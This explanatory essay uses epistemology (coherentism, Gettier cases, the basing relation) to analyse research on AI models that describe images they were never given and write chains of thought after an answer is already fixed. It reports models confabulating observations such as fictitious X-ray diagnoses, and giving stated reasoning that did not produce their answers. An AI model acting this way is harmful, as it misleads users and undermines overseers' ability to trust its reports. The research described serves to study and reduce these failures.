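# When coherent reasoning leads AI systems to false conclusions

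## Coherence, explanation and evidence: the ideas needed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now commonly write out their reasoning before they answer a question or carry out a task. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, often looks like careful human thinking, with consistent steps that support one another and together explain why the conclusion should hold. Even so, the conclusion is sometimes false, or true only by luck. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long examined this kind of failure in people, and most of the vocabulary for describing it in machines comes from their work.

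Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching any X-ray. The models often described one anyway and based their answers on the description. Such an answer can be detailed and consistent. It can even be correct, because the wording of a question may give the answer away. Its fault must lie in how it relates to the world, because the description was not based on any patient's X-ray.

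### Truth, justification and the regress of reasons

Suppose a woman leaves her house in the morning, finds the street wet and concludes that it rained overnight. Her conclusion is true if it did rain, and justified if it is reasonable for her to hold it given the information she has. If a street-cleaning lorry wet the road on a dry night, her conclusion is false but still justified. If she had instead tossed a coin to decide whether it had rained, she would have no justification for her belief even if it happened to be true.

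Suppose instead that it rained at midnight, the road dried by three, and the lorry soaked it again at five. The woman's conclusion is now true and she has a decent reason for it, but the water she sees is not rain. Philosophers call cases like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes several. Her conclusion lacks grounding, which is the dependence of a conclusion on evidence that itself depends on the facts in question. The midnight rain made no difference to the state of the road at seven, so she could learn nothing about the rain by looking at the road.

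Justification is supposed to have some connection to truth. The American philosopher Laurence BonJour held that a theory of justification must come with an argument that people who follow its standards are at least likely to arrive at truth, in a passage that Hauptli (2013) quotes in *Lectures on Bonjour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 8*. A property that makes truth more likely is called "truth-conducive", and much of the debate about coherence is over whether it is truth-conducive.

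The argument starts from a regress of reasons. The woman believes it rained because the street is wet. She believes the street is wet because she sees that it is, and she trusts what she sees because the light and her eyesight are good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* sets out three ways the series could go. Foundationalists think it stops at basic beliefs, which don't get their justification from other beliefs. Infinitists think it never ends. Coherentists are usually taken to let it loop back on itself. But if she believes the street is wet because it rained, and believes it rained because the street is wet, she seems to have no reason for either belief.

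BonJour's reply, in a book of 1985, was that the regress gets the order of things wrong. Justification belongs in the first place to a whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified because it has a place in a coherent one. By coherence he meant more than the absence of contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, he also counted how well the beliefs fit together as probabilities, how many inferential links join them and how strong those links are, whether the system falls apart into unconnected pieces, and how many anomalies it leaves unexplained. The woman's belief in rain does well if it links up with last night's forecast, the full gutters and the damp newspaper on the step. A bone-dry car that has stood at the kerb since yesterday would be an anomaly. (BonJour said little about how to weigh these criteria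 when they pull in different directions.)

The long-standing objection is that beliefs could cohere without any contact with the world. If coherence depends only on how beliefs relate to one another, it is hard to see why a coherent system should match anything outside it. For any coherent system, there could also be another that is equally coherent but incompatible with it, such as one in which the lorry wet the road and a sprinkler wet the newspaper.

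BonJour tried to connect a system of beliefs to the world through what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which arise in a person without inference, as when the woman opens her door and finds herself believing that the road is wet. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, lays out how such a belief is justified, using BonJour's example of a red book on a desk. In the same way, the woman can reason that she has a spontaneous visual belief that the road is wet, that the light is good, and that spontaneous visual beliefs of this sort are very likely to be true in good light, so the road is probably wet. Although something outside her system of beliefs causes the belief, only other beliefs inside the system justify it.

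Twelve years later, in *Haack on Justification and Experience* (1997), BonJour gave this up. He conceded that a coherentist can build in something that looks like input from the world but can never guarantee that it is. The claim that spontaneous beliefs occur is one more claim inside the system, and a rival system can contain the same claim about its own beliefs. I know of no better description of the missing X-ray case.

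The model's text reports an observation that never took place, and the rest of the text relies on that report as it should rely on a genuine one. A reader who has only the text cannot tell that nothing was observed.

BonJour still thought that the right theory would have a large coherentist part. Many foundationalists agree that coherence can strengthen support that beliefs already have from another source. But under the usual assumptions about independent sources, probability theory implies that coherence cannot create support from nothing.

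### A coherent text and a coherent system of beliefs

Schlick (1934) argued in *The Foundation of Knowledge* that if coherence were the test of truth, a fairy story free of contradictions would be as true as a chemistry textbook. He was criticizing a theory of truth that most modern coherentists about justification do not hold. But his example also shows that a text's coherence is not enough to make it evidence about the world. Nobody would use a novel's description of a rainy night as a weather record, however consistent its details.

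Coherentists apply the idea of coherence to a person's whole system of beliefs, including beliefs about her own eyesight and memory. A chain of thought is only a text written for one occasion. It can be consistent with itself and still conflict with what the same model writes when the question is worded differently. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, note that this instability across prompts counts against the idea that models have stable, belief-like states. A reader can check a transcript's coherence by reading it, but checking the coherence of a system of beliefs would require asking the model a great many questions, and there might be no stable system to find.

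So a coherent transcript with a false conclusion does not refute the theory BonJour held in 1985, but it does refute the cruder assumption that a coherent explanation shows its source is connected to the facts. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, finds that assumption in research on interpretable AI and argues against it. He treats coherence as something one can assess without looking at the world, and grounding as a match between the explanation and what happens in the world. A match can be lucky, as the midnight rain was, so he requires a grounded explanation to keep predicting correctly when somebody intervenes. This brings his notion of grounding close to dependence, in which different facts would have led to different evidence, and so to a different conclusion.

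### From the wet street to the rain

The woman concluded that it had rained because rain would explain the wet street better than rival hypotheses would. This was not a deduction, since wet streets do not entail rain. Philosophers call it inference to the best explanation, or abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the textbook rule: given the evidence and a set of candidate explanations, infer that the candidate that best explains the evidence is true.

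A well-known problem with the rule is that the best explanation somebody has thought of may be, in Bas van Fraassen's phrase, "the best of a bad lot". If the woman considers only rain and a burst water main, she will choose rain without ever comparing it with the lorry. "Best" is also ambiguous. Chacón Sartori uses the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. A storm is a lovely explanation if it accounts for the wet street, the fallen branch and the neighbour's bad mood all at once. Chacón Sartori thinks that training pushes language models towards lovely explanations over likely ones. That is plausible, but he overstates it, since the human rankings that developers use in training are also meant to favour honesty.

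Likelihood, at least, has a rule. Bayes' rule in odds form says how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two hypotheses:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two hypotheses before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true as it is if the other is. Suppose that in the woman's town it rains on one night in five, so the prior odds of rain are 1 to 4, and that the street is wet on 80% of mornings after rain and 10% of mornings after a dry night. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Multiplying 1/4 by 8 gives 2, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of rain, a probability of two thirds.

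Counting mornings gives the same result. Out of 100 nights, 20 are rainy and 80 are dry. The street is wet on 16 of the mornings after rain and 8 of the mornings after a dry night, so 16 of the 24 wet mornings followed rain.

If the street were equally likely to be wet after rainy and dry nights, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 4. Similarly, if the model would have written the same description without seeing the X-ray, the description has a likelihood ratio of 1. However detailed it is, it adds no evidence about the patient beyond what could be inferred from the question.

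New information can also take a justification away. Epistemologists call such information a defeater and, following John Pollock, distinguish two main kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. The woman would have one if a neighbour with a reliable rain gauge told her that the night was dry. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false. She would have one if she learned that a street-cleaning lorry had passed at five. Lorries clean streets after wet nights too, so this is not evidence that the night was dry, but the wet road no longer supports the conclusion that it rained.

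Once the woman learns about the lorry, she knows the street would be wet whether or not it had rained, so the likelihood ratio falls to 1 and her odds of rain should return to 1 to 4. It would be a mistake to stay at 2 to 1 on the ground that nobody has shown the night was dry, or to treat the lorry as proof that it was. She should now think a dry night more likely than a rainy one, but only because most nights in her town are dry. The gauge reading is separate evidence with its own likelihood ratio, well below 1, so it can lower her odds of rain further.

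Defeat can be partial, and it can be undone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man hears drops on his window and his wife tells him that the neighbour is spraying the house with a hose. If she has the look she gets when she is teasing him, her words may weaken his belief that it is raining without destroying it. If the woman in the street learns that the lorry was sweeping without water that morning, her original reason regains its force.

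### Confabulation, lies and mistakes

The word "confabulation" comes from the study of patients with memory disorders. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives its classic sense as confidently producing false narratives that fill gaps in knowledge. Healthy people also do this when prompted. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol in which people answer questions they don't know the answer to. One question concerned GROUP BY, a clause that groups rows in the database language SQL. The answer wrongly described it as splitting a query into parallel parts, but followed the same template as a correct answer, moving from the clause to its mechanism to its use.

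For language models, the useful definition is slightly wider: a sincere-seeming account that fills a gap with plausible but ungrounded content, with no intent to deceive. It omits "false" because invented content can turn out to be true. "Sincere-seeming" leaves open whether a model can be sincere.

The example of the wet street helps distinguish confabulation from lying and from ordinary mistakes. A man who knows the night was dry but says it rained, in order to mislead, is lying. A woman who sees the wet street and concludes that it rained, when in fact a lorry wet it, has made an ordinary mistake from real evidence. Someone who never looked outside but, when asked about the weather, describes rain and puddles along the kerb in good faith is confabulating, even if it did rain.

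"Hallucination" is a looser term that people apply to almost any false or unsupported output. Asadi and colleagues reserve it for invented details within a genuine task, such as a made-up citation in an essay. They classify the description of a missing image separately, because that task itself rests on a false premise. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* defines confabulation as a subtype of hallucination in which the model gives the incorrect output regardless of how it is run, including with different prompts and random seeds. By that definition, a made-up answer that disappears under a better prompt is not a confabulation, though it may well be one in the ordinary sense.

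### How models come to write reasons

Developers first train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. They then train it on sample conversations and on human rankings of its answers. As Millière and Buckner explain, the most advanced models go through another stage that teaches them to produce a chain of thought before they answer. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training raises the probability of the text that led to correct ones. The reward mostly depends on the final answer.

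Prediction by itself does not tie the written reasons to evidence, because it favours whatever text is probable in context. People who write about an X-ray usually have one in front of them, so a description of an X-ray is a probable continuation of a question about one. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proves a small theorem to this effect for models trained on images and text. If the image can reduce the training loss, the measure of error, by only a tiny amount, then the best model that ignores the image comes within that amount of the best possible model, and more data of the same kind will not separate the two. But the accuracy gained from the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points across the paper's ten domains, and where the gain is large, training does penalise a model for ignoring the image.

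When training rewards final answers, two chains of thought that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one relies on the evidence and the other on a hint in the wording of the question. The reward does encourage useful reasoning, because it favours text that helps the model reach correct answers, but such text need not be a sound argument. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a chain of thought can be surprisingly uncorrelated with the correctness of its answer, and that models sometimes do better after training on invalid or even nonsensical chains.

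Models may still reason from evidence. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a network trained to predict tokens does nothing else. Finding out what a trained model does takes experiments. In the X-ray case, researchers can remove the image, or swap it for another patient's, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

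## Models that describe images they were never given

The simplest way to test whether a conclusion depends on evidence is to remove the evidence. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, licence plates, paintings and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions to leading models as plain text, with no images and no mention that any were missing. If a question also made sense as general knowledge, such as what phase the moon is in, they added "Answer based on the image."

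The models, all from 2025, included OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, they answered more than 60% of questions as if they could see an image. The researchers call the imagined picture a mirage, and the share of questions a model answers this way its mirage rate. A routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most models' mirage rates to between 90% and 100%. In the companies' own chat interfaces, the models detected the missing image more often, but a line reading "Number of attachments: 1" brought back similar rates.

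The models invented specific details. GPT-5 identified the tissue in a missing histology slide as kidney and described its filtering structures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle and described its branching fibres. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate and exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. When asked about a missing astronomical photograph, one model named Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon.

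The study counts mirages more crudely than these examples suggest. GPT-5 judged only whether an answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage, which would include a confident one-word guess that described nothing. Still, *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates, from 57.3% to 75.0%, for 14 models on 19,004 samples from ten domains.

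In medicine, the mirages tend to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from a skin photograph, heart tracing, brain scan, chest X-ray and pathology image that did not exist, 200 times for each type. Diagnoses of disease far outnumbered normal findings and refusals. Common answers included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which is roughly what a model might receive if an upload failed. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation. Ordinary training never shows a model what to do when the image is missing, so it may answer about the image that most likely goes with the question, and published medical images tend to show something wrong.

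### What a score owes to the image

A wrong diagnosis from no image is plainly bad, but many answers without images are right. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, and compared each model's accuracy with and without the images. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Ask every question with its image, and record the answers and the reasoning.
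2. Ask every question again without the image, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged and saying nothing about the removal.
3. Divide the accuracy without images by the accuracy with them. Asadi and colleagues call the result, as a percentage, the mirage score.
4. Compare the two sets of answers question by question, and compare both accuracies with what random guessing would achieve.

The first three steps are theirs. The fourth guards against misreading the third.

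Suppose a model correctly answers 75 of 100 four-option questions with the images and 70 without them. Its mirage score is 70 divided by 75, or 93%. Random guessing would get about 25 right, so the model beats chance by 50 questions with the images and by 45 without them. Its reasoning for all 75 correct answers may discuss shadows and fracture lines, even though it would have scored nearly as well without the images.

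The gain of five is a net figure. The images might, for example, have corrected fifteen answers and spoiled ten, which only a question-by-question comparison would show. The calculation also doesn't prove that the model ignored the images on the other 70 questions, since a model may use an image even when it could answer correctly without it. Replacing an image with one that calls for a different answer would directly test whether the model uses it.

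In the study, models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top. These percentages need the correction for chance. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Random guessing would get about half of them right, so measured against a model that scored 70% with the images, it would have a mirage score of 71%.

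Asadi and colleagues also state that in every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Counts later in the paper do not all fit this. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions about microscope images (32%) without seeing them and scored 68.8% with them, a gain of about 37 points. The counts may come from a separate run, but they suggest that the claim does not hold for every pairing.

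### Where the correct answers come from

Without an image, the model has only the text of the prompt and what it learned in training. In one experiment, researchers added a sentence naming the benchmark to the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose on both benchmarks they tried. A benchmark's name carries no information about any particular patient or cell, so it could help only because the model had learned something about the benchmark, such as which kinds of answer its writers favour, or perhaps some of the test questions.

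In a second experiment, the researchers trained a text-only version of Qwen 2.5 with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On a held-out test, it outscored every leading model with image access and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the questions contain enough clues for a high score without the images. It isn't a fair comparison of medical skill, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 examples of how the benchmark phrases its questions.

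The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. This is odd, because a missing image is a reason to distrust any description of it, but not to pick a less likely option. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models have two modes, and that a model acting as if it had an image uses patterns it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. However, the added instruction also asked the model to write out its reason, so the drop may have another cause.

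The researchers then tried to clean the benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which removed about three quarters of the questions. Luck accounts for a good part of that. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. With the images restored, GPT-5.1's score on the microscopy benchmark fell from 61.5% before the cleaning to 15.4% after it, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. A model that gave the same answers with and without the images would score zero on the remaining questions, because the cleaning removes everything it got right without them. The low score suggests that GPT-5.1 often repeated its wrong answers after it received the image.

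### Reasoning that reads the same either way

Asadi and colleagues report no noticeable differences between the descriptions models write with an image and those they write without one. Without an image, the models rarely mention the clue or statistical pattern that might have given them the answer. They describe a picture from which the answer would follow, so the stated reason may have played no part in producing the answer.

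The support for this finding is mainly a set of examples, and the paper describes no blinded test in which radiologists tried to tell the two kinds of reasoning apart. But the small text-only model, which could not read images, wrote explanations comparable to those of the large models, and in some cases the researchers could not distinguish them. That result alone provides much of the support for the finding. A fluent account of an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that the model examined one.

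The difference may show up inside the model even if a reader cannot find it in the text. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for it in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. The researchers were interested in answers that models give when an image is present, since a model might ignore a usable X-ray and answer from the question alone.

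The answer alone doesn't show whether this happened, so the researchers asked each question with and without the image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response given with the image "mirage-like". If the model had objected, when given no image, that it could not see one, they labelled the response given with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside cases where the model answered confidently both times but said different things, because the image might have informed its answer or merely prompted it to invent a different one.

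The label is only a proxy for whether the model used the image. Two matching responses could mean that the model ignored the image, or that it used the image and found what the question had suggested. The other label is no more reliable, because a model that reports having no image when none is provided may still ignore one that it receives.

To keep the wording of questions from revealing the label, the researchers made four paraphrases of each question and looked for groups in which some versions produced mirage-like responses and others did not. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from the activations. On balanced test sets, where guessing gets 50%, linear probes reading the networks' main internal state got 65–75% for Ovis and 57–72% for Qwen. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses got 58–67% for Ovis and 45–59% for Qwen. The probes'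 advantage over this classifier was about 13 points on the radiology questions but only one to three points in some other comparisons.

Probes did much better, up to 97%, when they received the difference between the activations with and without the image. But the label itself depends on how the model responds without the image, so a probe with access to that condition may have an advantage.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two kinds. The model either answers from the text alone or internally forms something like a false image and answers from that. They note that on the radiology questions, Ovis was less confident of the correct answer when given the question's text than when asked only "What is the answer?", so text alone seems a poor explanation for mirages there. They offer this as a hypothesis. Their evidence is correlational, and they have not altered the supposed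 false image to see whether the answer changes. Something about this behaviour can probably be read from the activations, but it is not yet clear what.

### The isolation objection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "isolation objection" for the old worry that coherent beliefs might be cut off from the world. The descriptions of the kidney slide and the heart-muscle slide illustrate this. Neither model was given a slide, yet each description is coherent, and the two contradict each other.

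BonJour, when he was still a coherentist, answered by requiring input from observation. His Observation Requirement says that beliefs about the world can be justified only if their system includes general principles according to which many kinds of cognitively spontaneous beliefs, those that arise without inference, are very likely to be true. The idea, in a passage Hauptli quotes, was that observation should in principle be able to confirm or refute any claim in the system that is not justified independently of experience.

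*Coherentism Discomposed* (Haack, 1992) showed that BonJour's requirement can be read in two ways. It may require a believer to believe that she has spontaneous observations and that they are generally reliable, or it may require her to actually have them. Whether it excludes a model that treats invented input as observation depends on which reading BonJour meant.

The model meets the requirement on the first reading. Its text reports what the X-ray shows, presents that report as an observation, and relies on the ordinary assumption that X-rays reveal fractures. A genuine radiology report need not contain anything more. The model fails the requirement on the second reading, because no observation took place. But that is a fact about the world, not a relation among beliefs, and a coherentist holds that only relations among beliefs justify. Haack noticed that BonJour switched between the two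 readings. BonJour first wrote that the requirement guarantees "at least apparent input from the world", but he dropped "at least apparent" later, when his argument needed real input.

BonJour also argued that a made-up system of beliefs would not stay coherent once somebody lived by it, because the observations it predicts would fail to turn up. If a system stays coherent and stable for a long time while observations keep coming in, he thought, the best explanation is that it is roughly true. Mirages partly support this, since Gemini 3 Pro at two different settings read the same missing newspaper as Spanish and as Chinese. But a single conversation contains only one of these readings, so the contradiction doesn't appear there. A model that invented the same melanoma every time would also be stable, even though the melanoma was never there.

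BonJour later found a deeper fault in the defence. To notice that the predicted observations are not turning up, a believer must be aware of which beliefs she actually has, and a strict coherentist cannot count that awareness as a source of justification. Without it, she has only more beliefs about her beliefs. This is partly why he gave up coherentism.

Haack's own view, which she calls foundherentism, requires experience but also lets beliefs support one another. In *Reply to BonJour* (Haack 1997), she compares justification to a crossword. The comparison fits mirages well because a person who never saw the clues could fill a grid with words that interlock perfectly. Externalists, who let justification depend on facts the believer may be unaware of, can also say that the model without an image lacks something.

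Even the second reading of BonJour's requirement is too weak, because it doesn't require the input to come from the thing being described. Suppose a hospital's software attaches another patient's X-ray. The model now has real visual input and may describe it accurately, but it isn't describing the patient in question. The diagnosis still lacks grounding because the patient's fracture had no effect on the image.

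### Training a model to decline

Models also have trouble in practice when they are given the wrong X-ray. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* describes TIDE, a two-stage training method that aims to make models refuse when the image does not support the question.

The first stage trains only the component that passes visual information to the language model. That component learns to match a question to the correct one of five candidate images or sets of images, without using any answers. The second stage teaches the language model to answer when it has the proper image and to decline otherwise. Each training question appears four times: with its proper image, with a blank one, with a wrong image from the same domain, and with a wrong image from another domain.

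The researchers used this recipe to train 15 versions of ten models, then tested them on 1,000 new questions, each again paired with four kinds of image. Before training, the models gave mirage answers to between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with blank or wrong images. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%, and every version improved. Another model judged the answers against captions of the images shown. People who checked a sample found that it flagged too many answers as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower.

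The averages for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, over four training runs show where the failures remain:

| Image shown | Behaviour counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, from another domain | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, from the same domain | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | Refusal | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Blank images are easy because the model can recognise a black rectangle without considering the question. A version trained on only correct and blank images learned to do this. It gave no mirage answers for blank images, but it gave them for 91.6% of questions with wrong images of either kind. Training to refuse unanswerable text questions also helped little, leaving the overall rate at 77.3%. The models needed training on images that didn't support the question, and even that removed only about a third of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures on images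 from the same domain.

Reducing mirages also led the models to refuse valid images. The four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of them, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. The lowest mirage rate in the headline range, 2.9%, comes from a version of another model, InternVL3-8B, that refused 44.3% of valid images and whose accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A model that refused everything would have no mirages, so the mirage rate means little without the refusal rate. Developers can adjust the tradeoff after training. In one run, making the refusal response less likely cut refusals on valid images from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a resulting mirage rate of 10.3%.

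A separate program can also check the image before releasing an answer. Miah and colleagues built a detector that measures how well the parts of an image match the question. Combined with other checks, it reduced mirage rates to about 6–7%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest detectors in the TIDE experiments left about as few mirages as training did. But a detector can only discard answers, and the trained model answered more of the valid questions correctly.

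Neither approach can catch every mix-up. TIDE trains a model to decline when the picture does not show what the question asks about. If the other patient's X-ray also shows a broken wrist, the question fits the image, and the model would need the name on the file to detect the mix-up.

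## Reasons written for an answer already chosen

Even a model that receives the right X-ray may take its diagnosis from a clue in the question and then describe a fracture line that really is in the image. The fracture line supports the diagnosis, but the model didn't use it to reach that diagnosis.

Epistemologists analyse such cases using the basing relation, the link between a belief and the reasons that actually produced or sustain it. Suppose the woman with the wet street believes it rained because of her horoscope, and would still believe it if the street were dry. When a neighbour asks why she believes it, she points to the puddles. In the terminology of *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz, 1997), her belief is justifiable but not justified, because she has a good enough reason for it but does not base it on that reason.

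Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief rest on a reason. On the most common account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, the reason must cause the belief in the right way. In Alvin Plantinga's example of the wrong way, a man sees Sylvia, drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief but wasn't his evidence for it. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes another account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or abandon the belief on losing the reason. This account is the easiest to test on a model, since researchers can delete a reason and see whether the answer changes.

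### How people explain their choices

Psychologists found this problem in people long before anyone could ask a language model for its reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of several identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, virtually everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

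In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of target answers, from 10% to 20%. Students who said "Tide" explained that it was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. These explanations may well be true, and about half of the students who gave a target answer would presumably have given it without the cue. Nisbett and Wilson concede that subjects may often have been right that something other than the word pairs mattered more.

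Nisbett and Wilson think that when people explain a choice, they judge what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind. A stocking's knit seems a plausible reason for liking it, but its place on a table doesn't. Their best evidence is an experiment in which subjects read a job applicant's file, judged the applicant, and then estimated how details such as a spilled cup of coffee had influenced their judgments. Observers who never saw the file guessed at the same influences. On the applicant's intelligence, the subjects' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98, so the subjects' accuracy needn't have come from self-knowledge. On how much they liked her, the subjects' reports correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the observers did about as badly.

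Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess from a general description. Their broad pessimism is open to dispute, because they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and a later reanalysis of the job-applicant data found evidence that subjects did have some access to their own reasons. But their test is a good one, and it applies directly to models. If a second model, given only the question and the answer, would write the same justification, then the justification provides no special evidence of how the first model reached that answer.

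The shoppers explained their choices after making them, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before its answer. The chain of thought therefore looks like the cause of the answer, and sometimes it is.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside models for their answers before the models had written any reasoning. They used five small models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Each model answered four sets of yes-or-no questions, after a prompt that ended "Let's think step by step:".

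The researchers recorded the activations at that final colon. They averaged the activations that preceded a "yes" and those that preceded a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = mean(yes) − mean(no)

The result, w, is a direction in activation space. For each new question, they measured how closely the activations pointed along w and used that to predict the answer. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

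| Question set | Sample question | AUC across the five models | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does a man at Iwo Jima speak into an iPhone? | 0.99–1.00 | 1 point |
| Social rules | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.99–1.00 | none |
| Sports | Could this footballer have gone in studs up? | 0.81–0.96 | 9 points |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.69–0.88 | 10 points |

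Cox and colleagues observe that the answer is harder to predict beforehand on tasks where reasoning helps more, which makes sense if the model works out the answer as it writes. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because their answers were usually predictable even though reasoning helped almost as much there as in logical deduction.

Predicting an answer from the activations doesn't prove that the model has settled on it. The activations may encode that an iPhone appears at Iwo Jima, while the model still needs the reasoning to get from there to "yes". So the researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correctly answered questions for each pairing of model and question set. In 18 of the 20 pairings, no more than 20% of the answers changed. On the dispositional account, most of these answers were not based on the written reasons.

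On a causal account the result is less decisive, because a belief can have two causes that are each sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a table that would stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the middle. The models could answer questions about anachronisms without the reasoning, but when Cox and colleagues replaced it with a subtly wrong version, between 52% and 78% of the answers changed, depending on the model.

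### Three ways to defend a wrong answer

To see what reasoning a model produces for an answer it would not normally give, the researchers took questions it had answered correctly and steered its activations towards the opposite answer. At every token after the prompt, they added a multiple of the vector w, positive to steer towards "yes" and negative to steer towards "no". As a control, they steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w always changed more answers than the control did. The control still changed many, especially in the smaller models, where the rate levelled off near the 50% expected from guessing.

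Another model, GPT-5-mini, then checked whether the reasoning behind each wrong answer contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. A valid argument from true premises cannot lead to a false answer, so each transcript should have a false premise, a conclusion that doesn't follow, or both.

Cox and colleagues use the term "confabulation" for reasoning in which a premise is false but the conclusion follows from it. For example, a model asked whether it is plausible that Lionel Messi shot a free throw normally gives a true premise and answers no. When pushed toward answering yes, it wrote "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered yes.

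In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One question described a fruit stand where limes are the cheapest fruit and asked whether it was plausible that limes are the cheapest. The model repeated that limes are the cheapest, then concluded that the statement was implausible.

"Hallucination" here has a narrower meaning than usual and covers only reasoning that fails both checks. In one example, a cardinal, a wren and a quail sit on a branch in that order, and the question is whether the wren is second from the left. The model wrote that it could work out where the cardinal and the quail were from the facts about the wren, and then answered no.

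In a random sample of 200 of these transcripts, the judge labelled 108 as hallucination, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and five as sound. The five "sound" labels must be mistakes. When the judge classified the same 200 again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The categories are also rough. In one "confabulation", a model read "Mel finished above Ada" and inferred that Ada finished above Mel, which looks more like an ordinary slip than an invented fact.

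More than half of the sample was therefore muddled, and muddled reasoning became more common as the researchers pushed harder. But a breakdown in reasoning probably doesn't explain the 47 confabulations, because it would be unlikely to produce the one false claim about Messi that makes the free throw plausible.

It is less clear that the answer came first in those cases. The push might have changed the reasoning, which then produced the answer. Cox and colleagues reply that in the non-entailment cases the answer changed while the reasoning stayed correct. That is a fair point about the limes example, but in the Messi example the false premise may have been the basis for the answer. Cox and colleagues also acknowledge that they applied the push to the answer tokens themselves, which could have forced a "no" after correct reasoning about limes.

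The results may not extend to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, which include today's leading systems. In the one such model tested, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the early prediction was weaker on every set except anachronisms, and pushing along w had a negligible effect.

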